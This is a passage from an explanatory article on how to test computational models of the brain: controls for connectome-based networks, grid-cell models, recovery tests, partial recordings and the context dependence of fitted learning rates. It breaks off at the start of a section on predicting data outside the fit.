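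The model first learned to copy an ordinary network that already walked well, having been trained on recordings of real flies, and then improved by reinforcement learning. The controls went through the same two stages. Jin and colleagues measured how far the fly's heading strayed from its target, in degrees:

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Fast turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
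| Connectome | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Rewired graph | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Connectome, all connections of strength 1 | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |

The connectome performed best in every test, even though the ordinary network had more parameters. The random graph's error of 125.36 probably reflects falling over rather than turning poorly, because a network of spiking neurons that fell over immediately in the same test scored 125.73. The size of the error means very little once a controller has fallen over.

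The rewired graph is the most important control, but it was at a disadvantage. Jin and colleagues gave the connectome its signed synapse counts but set every connection in the control graphs to a strength of 1. They argued that the trainable descriptors made further weighting unnecessary. The last row of the table shows otherwise for fast turns, where removing the weights from the connectome raised its error from 8.29 to 11.00.

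That row also allows a fairer comparison. When both graphs have unit strengths, the connectome's advantage over the rewired graph falls from 5.26 degrees to 2.55. That is still several times the typical variation between runs, so the pattern of connections does seem to help. The evidence is weaker when the connectome loses its descriptors as well as its weights. Its error was then 13.23 degrees, practically the same as the rewired graph's, although the rewired graph had kept its descriptors. The obvious missing control is a rewired graph that carries the real synapse counts and signs along with the swapped connections.

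Jin and colleagues also compared the connectome model with five standard designs of graph network. They made each of the five as large as one graphics card's memory allowed, which left them with between 4 and 16 numbers per neuron, compared with the connectome model's 32. The best of them got a reward of 145, and the connectome model got 334. Matching memory is reasonable for an engineering comparison, but the smaller size of the five networks could explain their lower rewards, so the result is weak evidence that the wiring matters.

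### A head start that came from the starting values

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a model of the fly's visual system. It has 45,669 neurons, about 1.5 million connections and only 734 trainable parameters, because neurons of the same type share theirs. The task was to report the direction in which an edge was moving. Dhiman began with a comparison that favoured the connectome and then removed its flaws one at a time. These are the differences after five training steps, where a positive number means that the control had the higher loss (its error on the task) or the higher activity:

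| Starting values | Control | Loss difference | Activity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the connectome | Random graph | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Same random values for both | Random graph | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Same random values for both | Rewired graph | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

The connectome network's lower loss disappeared when both networks started from the same random values. The original starting values had come from training on the connectome, so the random graph had started with values fitted to different wiring. The connectome network's lower activity would have suggested that the brain is economical. Dhiman credits the rewired graphs with removing this advantage, but about 97 per cent of it had already disappeared when the starting values changed, and the rewired graphs removed only the rest. Five different rewired graphs, each trained from three random starts, gave much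 the same result.

The study's weakness is that Dhiman trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps, all on the same batch of 12 stimuli. The network had to output the cosine and sine of the direction. If the loss is an average over those two numbers, as such losses usually are, a network that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5. Trained from random starting values, the connectome had a loss of 0.516 and the rewired graphs 0.517. In that case, neither had learned anything yet, so their similar losses don't show that they would learn the task equally well.

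The rewiring was also only partial. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each graph, about 0.17 per connection. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two thirds of the original wiring stayed in place. This makes the rewired graph a weaker test than its name suggests, but it can't explain the tie in loss, because the fully random graph tied as well.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Dhiman showed that a reported head start came from the starting values, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison that reuses trained values. That study can't show whether wiring matters in a fully trained network. Jin and colleagues trained for long enough to test this, and their results support the modest claim that the fly's pattern of connections helps this kind of network learn to steer this body.

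Better learning is not evidence that a fly steers in the same way. The model's connectome covers only the brain. The neurons that drive the leg muscles are in the nerve cord, and the trained decoder replaces them. Each model neuron also holds 32 separate numbers and updates them by a rule shared with every other neuron, which no fly neuron is known to do. The wiring might help learning for a reason that has little to do with how the fly uses it. For instance, its rough left-right symmetry could suit almost any controller of a symmetrical body. Jin and colleagues report that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity that were absent from the random graph. The rewired graph would have been a better comparison here too, because the model using it walked and turned tolerably.

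### Grid cells

The part being tested can also be the training task rather than the wiring, as it was in a long dispute over *grid cells*. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that form a triangular lattice. They seem to help with *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

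In 2018 Banino and colleagues trained a large deep reinforcement learning model to navigate and found units with grid-like firing in one of its layers. Cueva and Wei found related patterns in recurrent networks at about the same time, though many of their grids were square. These results suggested the attractive explanation that any network which has to integrate its path will develop grid cells. The 2018 model matters a great deal historically, but its units are doubtful evidence. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the theories in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and report concerns that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

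A control for this explanation keeps the task the same and varies everything else. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those showed grid-like activity, even counting networks in which a single unit qualified. The 10 per cent figure depends on which designs the researchers included. The more important finding is that thousands of networks learned to integrate paths without grid cells.

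Whether grids appeared depended largely on the readout. Researchers had trained the networks that developed grids to report position through artificial *place cells*, each of which responds at one location. Networks trained to report ordinary coordinates, or a distance and an angle, still learned the task but did not develop grids. The same was true of networks trained with place cells that respond at several locations, as many real ones do.

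The shape of the artificial place cells mattered as well. The usual choice was a narrow bump of activity minus a broader one, which leaves a peak surrounded by a dip. Any such shape is a sum of waves. In one dimension, with bumps of equal area and widths $\sigma$ and $s$, the amount of the wave with frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-s^2k^2/2}$$

With widths of 1 and 2, this is 0 at $k=0$, about 0.47 at $k=1$ and 0.14 at $k=2$. A single bump of width 1 gives 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so its waves get weaker as the frequency rises. Subtracting the second bump creates a peak at a nonzero frequency, and a network that must reproduce these targets with limited resources does best with units that repeat at the corresponding spacing. The modellers had built that spacing into the targets before training.

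Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had worked out much of this themselves in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Their theory also explains why the lattice is triangular. Firing rates can't fall below zero, and this favours a triangular pattern over a square one. They reported that their trained networks fitted neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models. In a 2022 reply to Schaeffer's group, they argued that grids appear in trained networks exactly when the theory predicts them.

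That defends the theory well but does little to support the slogan that path integration produces grid cells. If grids depend on the shape of the readout, then the task alone is not enough, as critics argue. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, repeated that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by other means. The need for fine tuning does not by itself refute the theory, because the brain might use just those settings, as Dorrell and Whittington point out. The more serious problem is that nobody has observed place cells with the required shape, and a plain bump fits the real ones better.

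The opposite control shows what path integration adds. Models that keep the special place cells but drop path integration still form triangular grids, but the grids fall into two groups tilted 30 degrees from each other. Real grid cells in the same group, or module, line up, and adding path integration to the task makes the models' grids line up too. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are best explained by a combination of path integration, biological limits such as low firing rates, and an accurate code for position.

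A network that develops grid cells may not use them to integrate paths. The review describes two studies of standard recurrent networks in which other units, which fire in parallel bands, apparently did the path integration. The networks could integrate paths without their grid cells. In the leading account of the real circuit, the grid cells themselves do the integration. So these networks reproduced the grid cells' firing pattern, but they seem to integrate paths by a different mechanism from the brain's.

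### How a comparison can mislead

A modeller can unintentionally put a lot into a readout, as happened with the grid-cell networks. A trained decoder can hide even more, as in the digital sphinx. One check is to freeze the network at random values and train only the decoder. Versions of the fly vision model trained this way performed consistently worse, so the decoder alone could not account for the full model's performance. Another check is to connect the decoder straight to the sensors. If the simulated animal still walks, the network between them was not needed.

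Unequal tuning is harder to spot. A connectome gives the connections between neurons but omits many other properties, such as how easily each type of neuron fires. Modellers often adjust the values of these properties until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values in the controls. Suppose wiring makes no difference, and each wiring's score at any setting is a separate roll of a die. If the modeller keeps only the settings at which the real wiring scored a 5 or a 6, the real wiring will average 5.5 and the control 3.5.

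Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, derives the size of this false advantage for scores that follow a bell curve:

$$\text{bias} = \sigma(1-\rho)\lambda$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the scores vary, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and $\lambda$ grows as the modeller keeps fewer settings. Liu also measured the bias with a placebo test, labelling one shuffled graph "real" and comparing it with other shuffled graphs. The graph labelled "real" had an average advantage in all six types of shuffling tested. In a model of the fly's sense of direction, this bias was 0.18, while the true connectome's apparent advantage over the same kind of shuffled graph was 0.42. The placebo test takes little extra work once the controls are built.

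Inherited starting values can distort a comparison for much longer than Dhiman's ten steps. Liu rotated the wiring of the same fly vision model by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do almost exactly what the original does if its readout is rotated too, so the two should perform about equally in a fair comparison.

| Error after further training | None | 2,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
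| Real wiring | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Turned wiring | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Spatially shuffled wiring | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |

With settings trained on the real wiring, the turned network did worse than a network that always reported no motion, which would have an error of 5.77. It also did worse than wiring whose spatial pattern Liu had destroyed, and still did after 20,000 steps of retraining. Yet the turned network has a known solution with an error of about 5.36.

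Tuning each wiring separately removes this bias, but it may produce settings that no animal has. Liu found a case of this in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. The real output wiring of its Kenyon cells, which carry the smell signals, beat a shuffled version by 9 percentage points even when each wiring was tuned separately. Among settings more consistent with what biologists know about these cells, the real wiring did 9 points worse. Which wiring did better depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests that this share is about 44 per cent. Near that value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately at only 1 of 120 settings, compared with about a third for the shuffled version. Since flies do learn about smells, the model is probably missing something, and we can't yet use it to judge whether the real wiring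 helps learning.

The control graph may also be a poor test of the claim, and sometimes the relevant control is missing. Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026), in *FlyCNS*, used a fly connectome to help choose which messages a simulated four-legged robot sent between its legs and a central controller. The connectome contributed only a slight bias towards sending 55 per cent of the messages up from the legs and 45 per cent down. The robot did much better than robots that chose messages in other ways, but the paper reports no run with an even split. The trained robot sent more messages down than up, the opposite of the connectome's bias, so the connectome is an unlikely source of its success.

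Rewiring a graph, the strictest of the usual controls, can still change more than the modeller intended. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foraging animals whose brains started from a compressed fly connectome or from randomised versions of it. The two groups showed no difference when averaged over the whole run, but the animals with randomised brains were ahead by the end. In the connectome, 0.012 per cent of the output from the smell receptors goes directly to the neurons that command movement. Degree-preserving swaps had raised this to about 10.6 per cent, which gave the controls a short cut from smelling food to moving towards it.

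When Park rewired the interior of the brain but left its sensory outputs and motor inputs unchanged, the difference in average fitness became negligible. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome raised its fitness in all ten repetitions. Rewiring the same number of connections at the same boundary without creating shortcuts did not. This last control is the most convincing because it separates the effect of the shortcuts from the effect of the rewiring needed to create them. Park recommends that researchers report the length of the paths from sensors to motor neurons along with the usual counts of inputs and outputs.

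The result can also depend on whether the control preserves the distances between connected neurons. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained a model built on a fly connectome to tell circles from stars. It was right 64 per cent of the time, while freely randomised graphs reached 70 per cent. The randomised graphs had much longer connections on average, so activity reached nearly every neuron within two steps, and the model ran for only three. The connectome did slightly better than the randomised graphs that kept the real distances. The two results are compatible, because long connections help with this task and only the second comparison removes that advantage.

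Some claims hold up under much stricter controls. Flies keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons, in which a bump of activity marks the current direction. Liu's model of this circuit maintained the bump in darkness at 42 per cent of 400 settings with the real wiring, and at none when fully rewired. The real wiring also did better when each version was tuned separately, and when connections were swapped only between neighbouring neurons. The model's memory of its heading therefore seems to depend on the pattern of connections.

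## Testing the fitting method on systems whose workings are known

A control model can show that a part matters to a model's success, but not that the fitting procedure gave that part the right values or that the best-fitting model is the right one. Nobody knows the correct answers for a fly or a person. In a *recovery test*, the researcher instead applies the fitting method to data from an artificial system whose workings are known, and checks whether the method finds them.

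In *parameter recovery*, the researcher compares the fitted numbers with the true ones. In *model recovery*, the researcher counts how often the model that produced the data also fits them best. The steps are the same for both:

1. Turn each candidate model into an artificial subject. Give it parameter values that a real subject might have, ideally those obtained by fitting the model to the real data.
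2. Generate data of the size and kind that the real study has, with the same amount of noise. If each person made 200 choices, the artificial subject makes 200.
3. Fit every candidate to each artificial data set from scratch, with the settings used for the real data.
4. Record the fitted values and the best-fitting model.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, perhaps a hundred times per candidate, and count.

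The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A method that works on a million noiseless measurements may fail on 200 choices.

### Reading a recovery table

Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. A "learner" prefers the machine that has paid better so far. A "repeater" tends to choose the same machine again, whatever it paid. A "mixed" chooser does some of both. The counts below are invented and assume 100 artificial data sets for each true model.

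| True model | Learner fits best | Repeater fits best | Mixed fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Repeater | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Mixed | 45 | 15 | 40 |

The method chose the right model in 215 of 300 cases, or 72 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But it usually fails to identify a mixed chooser, as the bottom row shows.

A researcher with real data knows which model won but not which one is true, and so has to read down the columns, which show how often each winning model was the true one. The learner won 145 times and was the true model in 90 of them (62 per cent), while the mixed model won 51 times and was the true model in 40 (78 per cent). A win for the mixed model is therefore stronger evidence than a win for the learner, even though the method correctly identifies the learner far more often than the mixed model. Both percentages assume that the three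 models were equally plausible beforehand.

The researcher can draw up this table before testing anybody, while there is still time to change the experiment. Making one machine suddenly stop paying might help here, because a repeater would keep choosing it and a learner would switch to another.

### Twenty networks and the odd one out

Researchers often compare image-recognition networks with human vision by attaching an adjustable readout to each network and seeing which then best predicts people's judgements. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this practice picks out the right network. They used about 4.7 million human judgements. In each trial, a person picked the odd one out of three photographs from a set of 1,854.

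Each network turns a photograph into a list of $p$ numbers, the activities of the units in one of its last layers. The readout remixes these numbers with a table of $p \times p$ weights, so a layer of 1,000 units brings a million free parameters. The similarity $S$ of two photographs is then the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The model treats the most similar pair as belonging together, and photograph $a$ is the odd one out with probability

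$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The "temperature" $T$ sets how random the choices are. If $S_{bc}$ is 2, $S_{ab}$ is 1 and $S_{ac}$ is 0, the probability of choosing photograph $a$ is 67 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 51 per cent at a temperature of 2.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks of varied design to the human judgements, then adjusted the temperature for each until its choices were as inconsistent as people's. (When 30 people judged the same photographs, the majority view of the other 29 predicted a person's choice 67.8 per cent of the time.) They used each network in turn to produce artificial judgements. They then fitted new readouts to those judgements for all 20 networks, including the one that had produced them, and compared how well each network predicted judgements kept back from the fitting. They ran 600 such comparisons for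 each of 18 amounts of data.

With a few thousand judgements to learn from, the method picked the true network less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, which is typical of a small study, it did so less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 5 per cent of the time, so the method does extract information, but one result from a study of ordinary size is poor evidence that the chosen network is the true one.

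A network can lose on its own data, probably because the contest restarts every readout from scratch and penalises remixing the network's numbers more than necessary. A network that needed heavy remixing to imitate people has to learn it all again from noisy judgements, whereas a rival that resembled people from the start has less to learn. This explanation is unproven, but it agrees with Avitan and Golan's analysis. The networks that fitting had changed most were the hardest to identify from their own data, and one network that predicted people well, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly won on data generated by other networks.

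Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, giving every readout 250,000 weights, so the number of free parameters did not explain the poor recovery. The method also could not reliably identify even the broad type of network. In an enlarged set of 30 networks, it correctly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, two very different designs, only 70.3 per cent of the time.

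Stricter readouts, such as a single weight for each unit or no fitting at all, made the true network easier to identify but predicted the real human judgements less well. A researcher who cared only about prediction would choose the most flexible readout, which was the worst for telling the networks apart. With that readout, several networks came close to the best accuracy that human inconsistency allows, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

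The exact rates are specific to this task and these networks. Avitan and Golan also warn that their results do not show how serious the problem is for recordings of neurons, which are a very different kind of data.

### Recording five per cent of a network

Recordings of neurons miss most of the circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects a fitted model. They trained one artificial network, the student, to imitate recordings from part of another, the teacher.

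They began with two teachers that could each keep a running total of an input, as an animal might when it weighs up evidence. In both, the neurons obey

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Jx + bu$$

where $x$ lists the neurons' activities, $J$ the strengths of their connections, $u$ is the input and $b$ sets how strongly it reaches each neuron. A neuron on its own forgets its input over a time of about $\tau$. The teachers remember for longer by different means.

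- In a *line attractor*, the neurons excite one another just enough to cancel the forgetting. A pattern of activity that feeds back on itself with strength $\lambda$ fades over a time $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.99$ that is $100\tau$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the pattern never fades.
- In a *feedforward chain*, the neurons pass the signal along, like people passing a bucket down a line. No pattern feeds back on itself. The memory lasts until the signal reaches the end, so a chain of 100 neurons remembers for about $100\tau$.

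Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of each teacher's neurons and fitted the recordings with a standard model that has five hidden dimensions. The fits were excellent for both teachers, and both fitted models were line attractors. Researchers score this by dividing the model's slowest fading time by the next slowest and counting how many doublings the ratio contains, and they have treated a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, even though the chain contains no such pattern.

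The fitted model has too few units to be a chain. A chain of five units could hold a memory for only about $5\tau$, so a model of that size can match a longer memory only if it has a pattern of activity that feeds back strongly on itself.

A second calculation shows how the false feedback arises. The student imitates a few neighbouring neurons near the end of a very long chain driven by random noise. It learns the connections between these recorded neurons correctly, but one of them gets its input from a neighbour that was not recorded. Neighbours this far along the chain have almost identical activity, so the student can predict this neuron almost perfectly from the neuron's own past. The student therefore replaces the unrecorded input with a feedback connection from the neuron to itself, with a strength close to 1.

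In this calculation, the student's units follow the same equation as the teacher's, with the same $\tau$, and the recording is infinitely long. So neither unrealistic neurons nor a shortage of data causes the error.

A student that imitated a true line attractor did recover it, even from a small share of the neurons, as long as the teacher was close to a perfect line attractor. So in these simple networks, failing to find a line attractor is evidence that there isn't one, but finding one doesn't rule out the chain. Several studies of real brains have proposed line attractors based on fitted models of this sort.

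The problem also occurred in nonlinear networks. Qian and colleagues tried four common training methods on recordings of 5 or 10 per cent of the neurons, and all four produced the wrong long-term behaviour. Many of the students settled into repeating cycles of activity that the teacher did not have. Adding extra units to the students to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

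### What a wiring diagram adds

None of these students had a wiring diagram. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave the student the teacher's connectome but not the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. Real connectomes also leave out these properties.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar fitted "student" networks to "teacher" networks whose activity was known. The wiring diagram, or connectome, often doesn't determine a network's activity by itself, because students with the teacher's wiring can perform the same task with different activity. When a student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance,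 but only if it had the teacher's connectome. The several teachers tested included networks based on two real circuits, one for movement in fly larvae and one for the sense of direction in adult flies.

An invented example shows how a few recordings can do so much. Two unrecorded neurons, U and V, respond to a stimulus with unknown strengths $u$ and $v$. One recorded neuron has three synapses from U and one from V, and its total input is 7. Another has one synapse from U and two from V, and its total input is 4. Then

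$$3u + v = 7, \qquad u + 2v = 4$$

so $u = 2$ and $v = 1$. Without the connectome, the four synapse counts would be unknown too, and countless combinations would give 7 and 4.

If V always responded half as strongly as U, the first recording would be enough, because $3.5u = 7$. In large networks too, according to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, the number of recordings needed depends on the *dimensionality* of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it contains, and not on the number of neurons. Ten thousand neurons that share three patterns may need no more recordings than a hundred neurons that share three. Researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first.

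The result is encouraging, but it depends on an accurate connectome and on model neurons of the right general kind. Its accuracy, though well above chance, is also some way short of exact.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) found that a model can get the mechanism wrong even when the recording is complete. The researchers used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes, and recorded all 36 units of the visual and command circuit they wanted to model. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate models as computer code, guided by how well each predicted the units' activity. The best candidate's prediction error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods.

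To see how the winning model worked, they calculated how a small change in each unit would affect the others. In the simulated fish, an early visual area drives a later one, and the neurons in the later area do not connect with each other. The model largely missed the connections between the areas and instead had the later neurons drive one another. As with the chain, the model had replaced an input with feedback, although this time the data included that input.

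Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with information about the circuit's structure, including which connections exist but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The new best model's errors in estimating how one unit affects another were more than 30 times smaller, and its recovery from a sudden disturbance was much closer to the true circuit's. Some of this improvement came from the supplied information, which had already ruled out the false connections within the later area. But the search itself found which connections excite or inhibit, and their relative strengths.

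Prediction error can even rank the correct model below one that describes no mechanism. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the sensory input from the true circuit, its activity died away, and it predicted worse than a rule that repeated the average of recent activity. Anyone comparing models on recordings that leave out an important input therefore risks rejecting the right one.

### False valleys

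A fitted model can also contain features that reflect only noise. Genkin and Engel (2020) found in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* that even the version that best predicts held-out data, which is usually chosen to avoid this problem, may have features the true system lacks.

They modelled the firing of neurons with a hidden state that moves like a ball on a landscape, jostled by random kicks. The activity tends to settle in the valleys, and the ball's position sets how often the neurons fire. The fitting program starts with a simple landscape and gradually reshapes it to make the recorded firing more probable. Unlike the weights of a large network, the fitted landscape is easy to interpret, because one can count its valleys.

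When Genkin and Engel fitted artificial data from a known landscape, the fitted landscape had roughly the right shape partway through. As fitting continued, it gained false valleys that matched noise in the data. These valleys hardly changed the accuracy on held-out data, which stayed almost level over a long series of different landscapes. Which landscape predicted best depended on noise in the held-out data, so it was close to the true one for some samples and had false valleys for others.

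Their remedy uses the fact that real features should recur in new data and accidental ones should not:

1. Split the data in two and fit each half separately, keeping every landscape the program passes through.
2. Measure each landscape's complexity, meaning how much structure it gives to the movement of the ball.
3. Compare landscapes of equal complexity from the two halves.
4. Keep the most complex ones that still agree.

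The landscapes fitted to the two halves of the data have to be matched by complexity because the program may find the same valley early in one half and late in the other. On artificial data, this procedure picked landscapes close to the true one. Genkin and Engel then applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. Both halves gave a landscape with two valleys, which suggests that the activity jumps between two states rather than drifting around one.

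This remedy removes errors that differ from sample to sample. It would not have helped with Qian and colleagues' chain, where even unlimited data lead to the false line attractor, so both halves would produce the same mistake. *How to Figure Out What You Don't Know*, from Neuroscience News, also reports that the approach may not suit every situation.

### Does a learning rate belong to the person?

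In psychology, the fitted numbers are often the main result. A common model of learning from reward gives each option a value $Q$ and updates it after an outcome $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the surprise that a person uses to update an option's value, $Q$. A second parameter, $\beta$, sets how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is $1/(1+e^{-\beta(Q_1-Q_2)})$.

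A change in one parameter can offset a change in the other. Suppose both options start at zero and option 1 pays 1. Someone with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 5$ then has a 73 per cent probability of choosing option 1 next, as does someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, because $\alpha\beta$ is 1 for both. After a second payment the probabilities are 86 and 82 per cent. Telling the two people apart would take several hundred choices made immediately after that second payment. In a short task, a parameter recovery test would therefore show fitted learning rates scattered widely around the true ones.

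Researchers often summarise parameter recovery as a correlation between true and fitted values, but a correlation can hide a consistent error. If the true rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the fitted ones are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect even though every fitted value is half the true one.

Even a learning rate that the method recovers well may not describe a lasting trait of the person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and the right answer paid off 70 per cent of the time. In the second, one of two boxes gave a gold coin 75 per cent of the time, and the good box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went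 with each of several pictures, and the feedback was always accurate. These were the average learning rates:

| | Butterflies | Changing boxes | Pictures and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| After no reward | Fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The same people seemed to learn from a reward eleven times as fast in one task as in another. The differences between tasks make sense, because acting on the latest result is useful when the good box keeps changing.

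People who learned relatively fast from rewards in one task did not reliably do so in the others. Eckstein and colleagues found a weak relationship between learning rates in the butterfly task and each of the other tasks, and none between the other two. The rate of learning from failures also changed differently with age depending on the task. It rose into early adulthood in the picture task, but in the box task it fell through childhood to a low at about 13 to 15 and then rose again. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could have published its trend as a fact about how children develop.

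Noisy fitting might have caused the weak relationships between tasks, so Eckstein and colleagues ran a recovery test. They simulated people whose parameters were the same in all three tasks and analysed the simulated data in the same way as the human data. In the simulations, each parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. Most of the relationships in the human data were significantly weaker, so noise in the method could not explain the difference. The clearest exceptions were learning from rewards in the first two tasks and randomness of choice in the first and third, where the human results were about as consistent as the method could detect.

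The simulated people followed the fitted models exactly, which real people may not do. If someone uses a strategy that the model leaves out, that strategy may affect the fitted learning rate, and affect it differently in each task. The best model also differed between tasks, and the one for pictures and buttons included a separate working memory. So either people change their learning rates to suit the task, or the fitted number measures something different each time. In both cases, it is unsafe to compare learning rates from different tasks directly.

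### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

Recovery tests need not involve rival models. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the standard methods of neuroscience to analyse a processor from early home computers and games consoles, a chip that engineers understand completely. An exact simulation gave them its full wiring diagram and the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

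Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether it could still run three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Others stopped only some games, because they carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that one game happened to need and another did not. Finding that a transistor is needed only for Donkey Kong therefore does not show that it is specialised for that game.

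The other methods gave similarly plausible results. Some transistors switched in ways that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples shown had a direct role in setting it. An analysis of whether activity in one region helped predict activity in another (Granger causality) correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction. It also falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six signals found the chip's clock, but this did not explain how the chip processes information.

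Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from chips in many ways. A method that fails on a chip might do better on a brain, whose regions may be more specialised. Their test also had no agreed score, since they judged each result by whether it brought them closer to what an engineering student knows. Still, the test shows that these methods can produce the kind of results neuroscientists publish without revealing how the system works. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of loading a whole game.

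### Several explanations of the same small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can check every possible explanation of a certain kind. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with tiny networks trained on logical functions. Although they could see every weight and all of the internal activity, they found many incompatible explanations that met the usual standards. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and different algorithms could match its internal activity.

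An invented network shows how this can happen. It has to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It adds the outputs of the first, third and fourth of its four hidden units, subtracts the output of the second, and answers yes if the total is above 0.5.

| Inputs | Either is on | Both are on | Only the first is on | Only the second is on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
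| On, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Off, on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| On, on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two hidden units alone give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which makes every answer right, and the last two alone give the same totals. One researcher could report that the network works out "either but not both", and another that it checks for each input alone. Each could point to a working circuit, though the two circuits share no hidden units. Silencing either circuit would change no answers, which might suggest that neither matters.

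The whole network uses both circuits, and recording the totals would reveal this, because they are 2 where either circuit alone gives 1. It would be a mistake to accept the first explanation that reproduces the answers without looking for others. One can list all the alternatives for a network of this size, but nobody can do so for a brain or a large artificial network.

### When the right answer is missing

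In a recovery test, the true model is usually one of the candidates, but in research on people or animals it probably isn't. Avitan and Golan call this the more fundamental limit of their own study. A method that fails a recovery test is unreliable for data of that kind, but passing shows only that the method can identify the true model when it is among the candidates.

If the mixed chooser were missing from the list in the slot-machine example, the learner or the repeater would still rank first on each of its 100 data sets, and the ranking would not show that both were wrong. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study of image networks by Yena Han and colleagues, in which one strict measure of similarity always ranked the right network highest when it was among the candidates. When it was not, the measure had trouble telling whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer.

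Researchers can test this situation by generating some of the data from a system that none of the candidates matches. This shows them which candidate tends to fit best when none is correct, and whether its lead differs from the lead a correct candidate would have. They can also set a rule for rejecting every candidate, for instance if even the best one predicts much less accurately than the noise in the data allows. But a flexible readout can make a wrong candidate accurate enough to pass. Several of Avitan and Golan's networks predicted the real human judgements almost as accurately as the noise allowed, and their designs are too different for all of them to work the way human vision does.

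## Predicting data and conditions the model was not fitted to

Since the right model may be missing from the candidates, a modeller can also ask the fitted model to predict results that played no part in the fitting. There are three common ways to do this, from weakest to strongest:

1. Predict held-out data from the same experiment, such as every tenth trial.
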